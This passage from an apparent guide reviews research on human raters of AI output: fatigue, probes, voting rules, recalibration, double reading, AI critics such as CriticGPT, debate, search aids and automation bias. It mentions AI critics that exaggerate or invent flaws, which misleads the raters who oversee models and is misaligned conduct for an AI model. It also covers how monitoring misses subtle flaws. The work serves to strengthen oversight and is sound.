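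These figures measure time since the last break, not hours at work. The 2016 trial gives some indication of how readers perform later in the day. Across its two groups, readers found cancer in about 0.85% of women, both in the first batch of the day and in later ones. But a typical reader got through only two batches a day, so this result isn't evidence about the seventh hour of a shift.

### Weeks of labelling text

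When raters label text, their standards may drift over weeks as well as within a session. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which the researchers interpret as a sign of labeling mechanically.

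The students might have been tired of the task, but they were also busy. The later batches coincided with coursework deadlines and approaching exams, and the students spread the work over more days. Their kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The software hid their labels from one another, but students working at the same moment could have talked. With three people and no answer key, the study can't separate these causes. It does show that a respectable overall kappa, 0.76 for the whole project, can hide a decline.

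### Fatigue, boredom, time pressure and pay

A fall in hits late in a session doesn't necessarily mean that raters need more rest. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people judged 900 items in 18 minutes. Their d′ fell by 1.09 standard deviations (of the changes in people's scores) without feedback, but by only 0.40 with periodic feedback on their performance. Nobody had rested, so much of the usual decline must have had a cause other than exhaustion. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that low motivation and effort lead people to adopt a stricter criterion.

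A few comparisons can help to separate the causes:

- If switching to a different task restores performance as well as resting does, boredom is the likelier problem.
- If hits fall only on busy days, raters probably have too little time for each answer.
- If the same raters check fewer sources when paid per item than when paid by the hour, the pay scheme is at fault.

Pay per item may lower performance from the first answer, without causing a further drop late in the session. The effect of a daily quota is easier to mistake for fatigue because it appears late in the day. A rater with 30 answers left at half past four will rush them even if they aren't tired, and an extra break would leave them less time.

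### Choosing a schedule

For answers that stay on the screen, sessions of up to an hour are a reasonable start, provided raters can stop sooner. The mammogram readers lost no measurable accuracy over that time, but the airport screeners said that, on average, screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that about 32 was ideal. The screeners also varied widely, and differences between them explained far more of the variation in hit rates than time or workload did, so one fixed limit would suit few people.

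Raters who monitor an agent live need shorter turns, perhaps 20 to 30 minutes, because they can't go back to what they missed. Where the agent's work allows it, a better solution is for the agent to pause for approval before any irreversible step, so the rater can take as long as the decision needs.

In self-paced work, breaks seem to improve comfort more than accuracy. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* reports a laboratory test by some of the researchers from the airport study. Professional screeners worked for an hour, some with ten-minute breaks and some without. Performance didn't fall in either group, but those who took breaks felt less distress. Buser and colleagues cite a study by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which novices did equally well with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks when they chose. When breaks do improve performance, the benefit may be brief, according to earlier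 work cited in *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*. Reducing distress justifies offering breaks, and the evidence favours letting raters choose when to take them.

There is less evidence for rotation, and the examples here are screening rules rather than experiments. European screeners move to another position or rest after 20 minutes. American officers stop after 30 minutes and spend about an hour away from the X-ray screen, though Speed and colleagues could not establish where the 30-minute limit came from. Moving a rater from checking reports to writing test prompts should relieve boredom, but moving them to another set of reports probably won't.

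The order of items matters even though reversing it didn't help the mammogram readers. A given reader was about 40% more likely to recall a woman at the front of a batch than one in fortieth place. If raters behave the same way and always judge model A's answers before model B's, model A will seem to have many more flaws even if the two are equally good. Giving each rater a separate random order removes this bias from the comparison without adding to the rating work.

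None of these studies tested a daily limit. An organiser might start with about five hours of checking a day, fill the remaining time with other work, and then randomly assign some raters to six hours. If those raters do as well in the last hour as in the earlier hours, the organiser can raise the limit, and otherwise can keep it at about five.

### Finding fatigue in the data

The basic comparison is between the first and last quarters of a session. The organiser needs to count both hits and false alarms, because different problems can reduce hits by similar amounts. The table shows what each problem would do by the last quarter to a rater who starts with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0.5.

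| Last quarter | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Measured d′ | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Stricter criterion | 54% | 3% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Lower sensitivity | 60% | 11% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A quarter of answers passed unread | 52% | 5% | 1.7 | 0.8 |

A rise in false alarms suggests lower sensitivity, and rest may help. It is harder to tell from hit and false-alarm rates whether a rater has adopted a stricter criterion for flagging or stopped reading the answers, so the organiser should also check which sources the rater opened. If the rater still opens them but flags less, a reminder of the consequences of missing a flaw may be enough. If the rater has stopped opening them, the organiser should review the workload, pay and session length.

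Speed alone is a poor measure of fatigue. The mammogram readers became 25% faster without catching a smaller share of cancers, and the students' speed didn't predict how well they agreed. A rater who speeds up may have become used to the work.

The main difficulty is the small number of probes. At two minutes per answer, a one-hour session contains 30 answers. With 50 probes added to every 1,000 ordinary answers, only one or two answers per session will be probes, and the last quarter will contain one in only about a third of sessions. Even ten probes from each quarter provide little evidence about one rater, because a rater whose true hit rate stays at 80% will appear to drop by 20 points or more about one time in five.

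To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, the organiser needs about 80 probes in each quarter of the session, which takes roughly 230 sessions. One rater working seven sessions a day would need more than six weeks, but 30 raters could do it in little more than a day. The schedule should therefore depend on the whole group's results. An organiser who worries about one rater can add probes to that person's sessions for a few weeks, spread evenly so that the ends of sessions don't look unusual.

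False alarms are easier to count. When flaws are rare, most flags on ordinary answers are false alarms, so a change in the share of answers flagged is an early sign that the false alarm rate is changing. This works only if the answers appear in random order, because otherwise the later ones may really be better or worse.

Letting raters stop when they like can make fatigue hard to see in the results. Tired raters leave, so those still working after 50 minutes are the ones who cope best with long sessions. Comparing their results with everyone's first ten minutes may show no decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by repeating their analysis of recall rates and speed using only sessions above a given length. An organiser can likewise compare the start and end of the same long sessions, and should occasionally ask volunteers to work for a fixed time so that the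 results include people who would normally have stopped.

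## Combining the judgments of several raters

Even a rested rater misses some flaws, so many organisers have several people judge the same answer. This helps when one rater misses a flaw that the others notice, but if most of them miss it, a vote can be less reliable than a single rater.

### What a majority vote does

Suppose three raters judge a flawed answer separately, and each has a chance p of flagging it. The chance that all three flag it is p³. The chance that two particular raters flag it and the third doesn't is p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. A majority therefore flags the answer with probability

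p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three raters work independently and each has probability p of catching a flaw, the majority catches it with probability 3p² − 2p³. That is 90% when p is 0.80, but only 35% when p is 0.40. The gain over a single rater is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below a half. Adding more raters then lowers the detection rate further, and with p at 0.40 a majority of seven catches the flaw only 29% of the time.

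The same thing happens in RLHF comparisons. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters preferred the fluent but mistaken answer, a majority of three would prefer it 65% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority's choices would score that answer about 0.6 higher than the other one, instead of 0.4 higher.

A majority vote can catch fewer subtle flaws than a single rater, even when the raters have a good average hit rate. Suppose a batch contains 10 obvious flaws, which each rater catches 90% of the time, and 10 subtle ones, which each rater catches 30% of the time. A single rater finds 12 flaws on average, three of them subtle. A majority vote of three raters also finds about 12, but only about two of them are subtle. An organiser should check the hit rate for each type of flaw before relying on a vote.

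Majority votes are much better at removing false alarms. If three raters each wrongly flag 4% of sound answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority vote wrongly flags about 0.5%.

### When rare targets turn a group against the right answer

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues tested group judgments on images of white blood cells. People had to say whether each cell was a blast, which in these images meant a cancerous cell.

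The first study reanalysed two experiments with 96 students, who knew roughly what share of the images showed blasts and received feedback only during practice. For each image, the researchers drew seven students' judgments at random and took the majority answer. When between 25% and 75% of the images showed blasts, groups generally had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than individuals. At 10%, individuals missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. Groups missed more, and their miss rate rose as group size increased from one to seven. At 90%, groups raised more false alarms than individuals, and their false alarm rate also rose with group size.

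Adding people didn't help because rarity had made them all cautious in the same way. The individual miss rate was only just above half, so this study shows where voting starts to fail but doesn't measure how badly it can fail.

### A field experiment on a labelling platform

In the second study, 290 participants each judged at least 200 images on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two-thirds of the images were work items, which came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. The rest were known-answer items, and participants learned the right answer after each one.

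The researchers randomly divided the platform's users into four groups. Blasts made up 20% of the feedback items for two groups, the same share as in the work itself, and 50% for the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no, and the other used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

Balanced feedback led people to miss fewer blasts and raise more false alarms on the work items, although the share of blasts among those items stayed the same. Adding probes has a similar effect.

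Participants who gave probabilities earned points based on the squared difference between their answer and the truth, which counts as 1 for a blast and 0 for any other cell. Honest answers earn the most points on average under this rule. Someone who thinks a blast is 30% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 0%.

With 20% feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of blasts whether they gave probabilities or yes-or-no answers. But when the researchers combined nine people's answers, the groups that gave probabilities missed far fewer than the yes-or-no groups. Averaging probabilities takes into account how unsure each person is. If five people put the chance of a flaw at 40% and four put it at 80%, a majority vote passes the item, while the average is 58%.

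### Recalibrating the answers

Stated probabilities can be consistently too high or too low. Epping and colleagues corrected for this with a formula that turns a stated probability p into an adjusted one, f:

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. An α above 1 moves the answers away from 50%, and a positive β raises all of them. The researchers estimated both numbers from the known-answer items and applied them to the work items. For example, with α at 3 and β at 2.8, a probability of 36% becomes about 75%, while one of 10% falls to about 2%.

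The researchers first recalibrated each person's answers separately and averaged the results across nine people. With 20% feedback, these averages were much too low. For example, roughly three-quarters of the images with an average between about 29% and 43% actually showed blasts. They then recalibrated the averages too. The table gives the miss rates with 20% feedback.

| Answers | One person | Nine people combined |
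|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 28% |
| Probabilities as given | 35–40% | Below 28% |
| Probabilities recalibrated for each person | 58% | About 55% |
| The same, with the group average also recalibrated | – | About 9% |

Recalibrating the group's answers cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Recalibrating only individuals' answers lowered their false alarms from 10–15% to about 3%, but made them miss more than half of the blasts. Epping and colleagues note that individual corrections are unstable because each person judged only a modest number of known-answer items, and that these corrections can go too far when targets are rare.

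Averaging accurate individual probabilities can also give a poor group answer because it doesn't account for people having different evidence. Suppose 20% of cells are blasts, and each of nine people sees a sign that is twice as common in blasts. Each should say 33%, so the average is also 33% and the group passes the cell. But if the nine signs were unrelated, the combined evidence would make a blast about 99% likely. Real people notice many of the same signs, so the right answer is somewhere in between and can be estimated using items with known answers.

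The researchers always recalibrated individual raters before recalibrating the group averages, so the study doesn't show whether recalibrating individuals was useful. An organiser could test this by comparing results with and without that step.

Epping and colleagues then trained image-recognition models on each set of labels and tested them on images they hadn't seen. Most of the differences between the sets of labels also appeared in the models. Among models trained on labels from the 20% feedback groups, those trained on the recalibrated group labels missed the fewest blasts. Models trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. In every case, the models' probabilities were less accurate than those in their training labels, so a developer would still need to check the finished model.

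All of this concerns one yes-or-no question about cell images, and the 20% prevalence is high compared with the rate of flaws in a good model's answers. The method requires only probabilities and known-answer items, so raters of text could try it. Their pay should depend on their scores, not their rank, because people competing for the top places may gamble on extreme answers.

If known-answer items are flawed much more often than ordinary ones, the organiser should lower the recalibrated log-odds to correct for the difference. For example, if half of the known-answer items are flawed but only 2% of the ordinary ones are, the organiser should subtract about 3.9, the natural logarithm of 49. This assumes that raters respond to a given flaw the same way in both sets. The organiser can then choose a cut-off probability that reflects the stakes, such as 50% if misses and false alarms are equally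 bad, or 2% if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Two readers instead of one

Many clinics have two people read each scan, but evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried having people search in pairs, which was among the remedies that failed. According to Chen and Howe, it failed because when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

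*Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, by Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, reports a better result. Students searched 1,000 mammograms, 2% of which contained an artificially inserted tumour, and could correct accidental key presses. Some pairs sat together and agreed on an answer. Other pairs worked in separate rooms, and the researchers counted a flag from either person as a flag from the pair.

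| Arrangement | Tumours missed alone | Tumours missed by pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same room, joint answer | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Separate rooms, either flag counts | 6.5% | 0% |

Pairs in the same room became better at telling tumours from normal tissue, perhaps because they could discuss suspicious areas or tried harder with someone else present. Pairs in separate rooms gained from a lower criterion, since only one of them had to flag an image.

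These tumours were easy to recognise once someone looked at them. In a second experiment, with several kinds of mass to find, individuals missed 17% of the rare cancers. If two people's misses were unrelated, pairs would miss about 3%, but they missed about 6%. The experiment had 12 pairs, so this only weakly suggests that people's misses overlap more when the task is harder. Reversing the order of the images for one reader made no clear difference, as in the English breast-screening trial.

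Clinical studies also disagree. Kunar and colleagues describe two reviews of double reading. In one, double reading found more cancers and led to fewer women being recalled for further tests. The other, of digital mammography, found no significant difference in cancers found or false alarms. Becker and colleagues consider the evidence on rare targets inconclusive and warn that a second reader may cost too much.

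According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, having a third reader settle disagreements between the first two reduces recalls with little loss in cancers detected. Second readers who don't know the first reader's verdict find more cancers and recall more women. Independent first judgments therefore matter in everyday rating as well as in practice exercises.

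The clearest figures come from the Norwegian breast screening programme. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed the records of 487,118 women. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently and discussed the case if either saw anything suspicious. This process found 3,024 cancers. In 697 of these cases (23%), one of the two radiologists had judged the mammograms normal. A single radiologist would on average have flagged about 88% of the cancers found.

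The radiologists discussed about 50,000 women's cases and dismissed roughly 60% of them without further tests. This spared many healthy women, but 117 of those dismissed were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. Although some of these cancers may not have been visible earlier, a discussion can overrule a reader who was right.

### Estimating what both raters missed

When two raters check the same material, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many flaws neither found. Suppose one rater finds 12 flaws in a long report, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second rater found 8 of the first rater's 12, which suggests a hit rate of two-thirds. If 10 flaws are two-thirds of the total, the total is 15:

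estimated total = (first rater's flaws × second rater's flaws) / shared flaws = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

Together the two raters found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different flaws out of an estimated 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so about one remains. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It also assumes that the flaws one rater found are no easier than the rest for the second rater to find, which is usually wrong.

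In the earlier batch with 10 obvious and 10 subtle flaws, each rater finds 12 on average, and they share 9, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives a total of 16. Together the raters have found 15, so one flaw seems to remain, but there are five. Both raters missed the same subtle flaws, and a flaw that neither finds can't affect the calculation.

The shortfall can be large, as in the Norwegian data. If the two readers were equally good, the formula gives an estimate of about 52 cancers missed by both. But 735 women whose mammograms had looked normal to both readers were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. Many of those cancers would have been invisible on the mammogram or not yet present. Martiniussen and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers, looking back, could see 20–25% of such cancers in the earlier images. Here that would be about 150 to 180 cancers, roughly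 three times the estimate. The comparison isn't exact, because reviewers who know there is a cancer see more than readers who don't.

It is therefore safer to treat the estimated number of remaining flaws as a minimum. A high estimate means that the report needs another check, but a low one doesn't show that the report is sound.

Probes can reveal how much raters' misses overlap. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, developed a method for one person who searches the same displays twice. If misses are random, the share missed both times, P12, should equal the two miss rates multiplied together, P1 × P2. If some targets are impossible for that person to find, P12 will be higher. The share of impossible targets is

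d = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

where d has nothing to do with d′. When people looked for clearly visible letters, d was close to zero. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a conference abstract, describes what happened when displays included a faint letter. People missed a target on both viewings in 17.8% of displays that paired a faint letter with a clear one, compared with 4.8% of displays with two clear letters.

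An organiser could apply the same formula to two raters. Suppose each misses 30% of the probes and both miss 20%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 9%. The formula gives a d of 0.18, so neither rater can detect about 18% of the probes, and both missed only about 2% by chance. A third rater with the same training would add very little. In a follow-up, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) found that drawing a box round every letter helped people find the faint ones, so people may need help with where to look more than another colleague.

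### How many raters to use

Recent papers on the number of raters seem to contradict one another. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated different ways of allocating a rating budget, using real judgments of content such as toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. They concluded that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons between two models more reproducible without raising the total number of ratings. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two.

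Much of the disagreement comes from what each study wanted to measure. If the aim is an average, such as the share of a model's answers that raters flag, more answers usually help more than more raters. With N answers and K independent ratings of each, the variance of the average is

V/N + D/(NK)

where V is how much the answers really differ and D is how much raters disagree about the same answer. For a fixed total of NK ratings, this is smallest when K is 1. Korn and Welty likewise recommend more items when the goal is to compare a model with the majority's verdict. They recommend more raters when the goal is to capture the range of opinion, for instance on whether a joke is offensive.

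The formula leaves out raters' personal habits. If one strict rater judges 500 answers, all 500 ratings share that strictness. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for how each rater behaves across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for a set of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments.

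None of these studies examined how many raters it takes to catch a subtle flaw in one answer, so their numbers are a poor guide to that. To measure a model's flaw rate, a sensible plan is to assign most answers to one rater each, spread the answers over many raters, and have two or three raters judge a random sample to measure disagreement.

### Lenient and severe raters

Statistical models can adjust for raters who are unusually strict or generous. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. For scores on a scale such as 1 to 7, it assumes that

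ln(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the output, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion being rated, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ is how reluctant that rater is to move from score k − 1 to score k. A rater who avoids both ends of the scale has an unusual pattern of τ values. The model estimates all of these together, so having a strict rater doesn't lower an output's estimated quality.

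The researchers applied the model to OpenAI's data on news summaries, which 15 trained raters had scored. Three raters tended to be severe and three lenient. In the raw averages, an older model called T5 scored highest among the AI systems. After adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above it and above the human-written summaries.

This new ranking is less certain than it looks, because the adjusted scores may not be on quite the same scale. The researchers fitted the statistical model separately to each system's summaries, since the data couldn't support a single model of all the systems. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

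The method also needs raters' work to overlap. If one rater judges only model A and another judges only model B, it is impossible to tell whether a lower score reflects a worse model or a stricter rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five ratings per output, with raters mixed across the outputs.

A rater who notices missing conditions that colleagues overlook will give lower scores, and the model may correct for this as if it were strictness. Known-answer items can distinguish strictness from better detection. If the low-scoring rater has a higher d′ than the others, the organiser should find out what that rater is noticing before adjusting any scores.

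### Choosing a rule

The number of raters who must flag an answer acts as a criterion for the whole group. The table compares four rules on 1,000 answers, 20 of them flawed. Each rater has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0.75, and the calculation assumes that raters' mistakes are unrelated. The expert sees only the answers on which the raters disagree, and confirms 90% of the real flaws among them and 5% of the false alarms.

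| Rule | Flaws found (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Rater judgments | Expert reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 12 | 39 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 13 | 5 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Any flag from two | 17 | 77 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Two raters, expert settles disagreements | 16 | 5 | 2,000 | 85 |

A majority vote works well when raters catch most flaws of every important type and false alarms are the main problem. It is a poor choice for subtle flaws, because the other raters outvote the one who noticed the flaw.

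Acting whenever a single rater flags an answer is better when a miss could do serious harm and a false alarm does little, for example when the developer only delays the answer to review it again. It is less suitable for training data, because the model would learn from dozens of false alarms.

For subtle flaws, expert review of disagreements is usually the best choice if experts are available. In this example, it finds more flaws than the majority vote, raises about as few false alarms, and needs a third fewer rater judgments. The expert should see the sentence each rater marked and the reason given, and should check the evidence instead of counting votes. Cases where two raters flag different sentences should also go to the expert. In Chen and Howe's experiment, a reviewer stepped in when two people marked different places.

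The table probably overstates the performance of every rule that uses more than one rater, because real raters often miss the same flaws. An expert who reviews only disagreements will also never see a flaw that both raters missed, so the organiser still needs probes and occasional expert checks of unflagged answers.

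## Giving raters search tools and AI critics

When several raters miss the same flaw, adding another with the same training helps little, but an AI model may notice it because people and models make partly different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared 416 online raters with two models, Sonnet and Gemini, on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet.

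People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 78% of the time. Combining the two models in the same way would improve accuracy less, because they tended to fail on the same questions. The researchers chose tasks that were hard for models, so the potential gain may be smaller on other tasks.

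### OpenAI's code critics

An AI critic is a model that points out possible flaws in another model's output. In the best-known experiment, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to quote parts of ChatGPT's answers, mostly code, and comment on the problems in them (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They knew where the bug was, so they could easily tell which critiques had found it. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

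ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only inside the folder "/safedir". The function checked only that the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder named "/safedir2". CriticGPT identified this bug but exaggerated other issues in the same code.

For comparison, contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT reviewed code without AI help. They had a median of five years' Python experience, took about 50 minutes per answer, and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the paper shows the catch rates only in a bar chart. The researchers think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews. Some contractors also lacked knowledge of particular Python libraries.

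The researchers also tested CriticGPT on natural errors, which earlier raters had found in ChatGPT's code. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. This figure measures preference, not the share of errors detected. Because people had already found every error in the test, it left out natural errors that people overlook.

Contractors working with CriticGPT edited its critique, often keeping or deleting its comments and less often adding their own. These teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems, though unaided people invented fewer still. People therefore seem to have contributed mainly by removing false claims. An organiser who also wants raters to find what the critic missed should ask for that separately.

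CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and contractors may have believed some mistaken critiques.

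In the experiment closest to an RLHF comparison, critiques didn't significantly help contractors choose the working program from a pair. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running either program. The problems were so hard that the researchers had sampled many programs to find ones that worked, but they generated only one critique of each program.

### Newer critics and debates

OpenAI has since written that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. Its newer code reviewer, based on GPT-5.1-Codex, can access the whole codebase and run code. It finds more real bugs than GPT-5 did, and a larger share of its comments are right. Developers can tell it to report as many problems as possible (a low criterion), which makes sense if a rater will check every comment, or only the most serious ones (a high criterion), which makes sense if nobody will.

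In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that each model will expose the other's mistakes. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. In their own experiment, raters who saw one AI argument for a sentence's accuracy and one against it did no better than unaided raters.

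Recent papers are more favourable to debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that it helps human judges, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that it helps judges weaker than the models they assess. An organiser could try debate on items with known answers, but the evidence for search tools is easier to apply.

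### Search results

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 Americans to rate the accuracy of chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Each person saw three true answers, three slightly wrong ones and three badly wrong ones. Some people saw only the answers, some also saw the top three Google results for the question, and others ran a search themselves.

| Help | True answers | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong |
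|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered people's ratings of false answers but not of true ones, so the effect wasn't just general suspicion. The gap between ratings of true and slightly wrong answers grew from 0.3 points to 0.6 when people were given results and to 0.7 when they searched for themselves. People still rated slightly wrong answers above the middle of the scale.

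The questions were also easy to look up, and about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer. For obscure claims, a search may find little, or find pages that repeat the mistake. Nahar and colleagues cite research by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people more likely to believe misinformation. Raters therefore need practice judging sources as well as finding them.

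### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. They showed different parts of its work to different groups of raters. The results below are for 280 sentences that the fact-checker was unsure about.

Only search results with quotations improved raters' accuracy overall. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time, and raters who saw the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 61.5% and 64.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

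Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking. It can do harm even when average accuracy hardly changes. When Shi and colleagues gave some raters three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, the accuracy of three-person groups went from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Another kind of help, in which Gemini split a task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers, had a similar effect.

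These comparisons were observational, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They still suggest that an organiser should measure accuracy separately on items where the AI is wrong, because a rater's independent judgment is most valuable there.

### The Greek teachers

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people correct a mistake less readily when they think a machine made it. The researchers showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and the others saw one with a single correct answer, for which it was 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked them for their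 own mark.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the error under the human label. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label had no detectable effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out one of the same size.

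Teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark were still off by 1.4 points in the harsh case and 1.9 in the lenient one, even though the list contained everything they needed to work out the fair mark. Seeing any verdict first may therefore matter more than who gave it, but the study can't confirm this because every teacher saw a suggested mark.

An unfairly harsh AI mark is like a problem invented by a critic, so raters who behave like these teachers may leave some of a critic's false alarms uncorrected. Teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology seemed to defer more to the harsh AI mark, though the differences between groups were uncertain. Raters who are familiar with AI should still get this part of the training.

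Some experts instead give AI predictions too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists did this, and that they also treated the AI's prediction as if it were unrelated to their own information. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance. Telling every rater to be more sceptical of AI would therefore make some of them worse.

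### When flaws are rare

Errors were far more common in most of these experiments than in a good model's answers, so the experiments provide little direct evidence on how AI cues work when flaws are rare. Suppose, for example, that a critic flags 80% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. If 20 of 1,000 answers are flawed, it flags 16 flawed answers and 98 sound ones. Only 14% of its flags are right, so raters may get used to dismissing them.

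The 886 answers that the critic passes contain only four flaws. The table assumes that the rater has a d′ of 2, considers misses and false alarms equally bad, sets the best criterion for each group, and makes mistakes unrelated to the critic's.

| Answers | Flawed | Best c | Flaws the rater finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, without a critic | 20 | 1.95 | 17% |
| The 114 that the critic flags | 16 | 0.91 | 54% |
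| The 886 that the critic passes | 4 | 2.70 | 4% |

The critic helps the rater find about nine flaws instead of three. But the rater will almost never find a flaw that the critic has missed, because the rater reasonably expects no flaws in the answers the critic passes. Most probes should therefore go among those answers and contain the kinds of flaws that the critic tends to miss. Adding 94 such probes would raise the share of flawed answers in that group to 10%.

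### Dividing the work

The simplest arrangement is to show raters the critique from the start, as OpenAI did. This may save time, but the organiser never learns what the raters would have noticed alone, and they may only edit the critic's list.

Raters can instead judge the answer first and then read the critique. Jain and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI advice. Shi and colleagues suggest trying this order on safety tasks but didn't test it. This order takes longer, but it lets the organiser count how often raters correct a mistake after reading the critique and how often they abandon a correct judgment.

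A third arrangement is to accept the AI's verdict when it is confident and send only doubtful items to people. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and took the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict as its confidence. The fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. They sent the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less to people, who were more accurate on them by majority vote (71.3% compared with 60.5%). The combined accuracy is

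AI accuracy + share sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − AI's accuracy on them)

which is 87.7% + 14.6% × 10.8%, or about 89.3%. When the raters also saw search results and quotations, the figure rose to 91.3%. Practice probably explains part of that rise, because raters in a later round reached 90.3% without any help.

Routing also keeps raters from seeing some mistakes. The fact-checker was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and its confidence was above the threshold for about 125 of them. An organiser who routes items this way should still send raters a random sample of the high-confidence verdicts.

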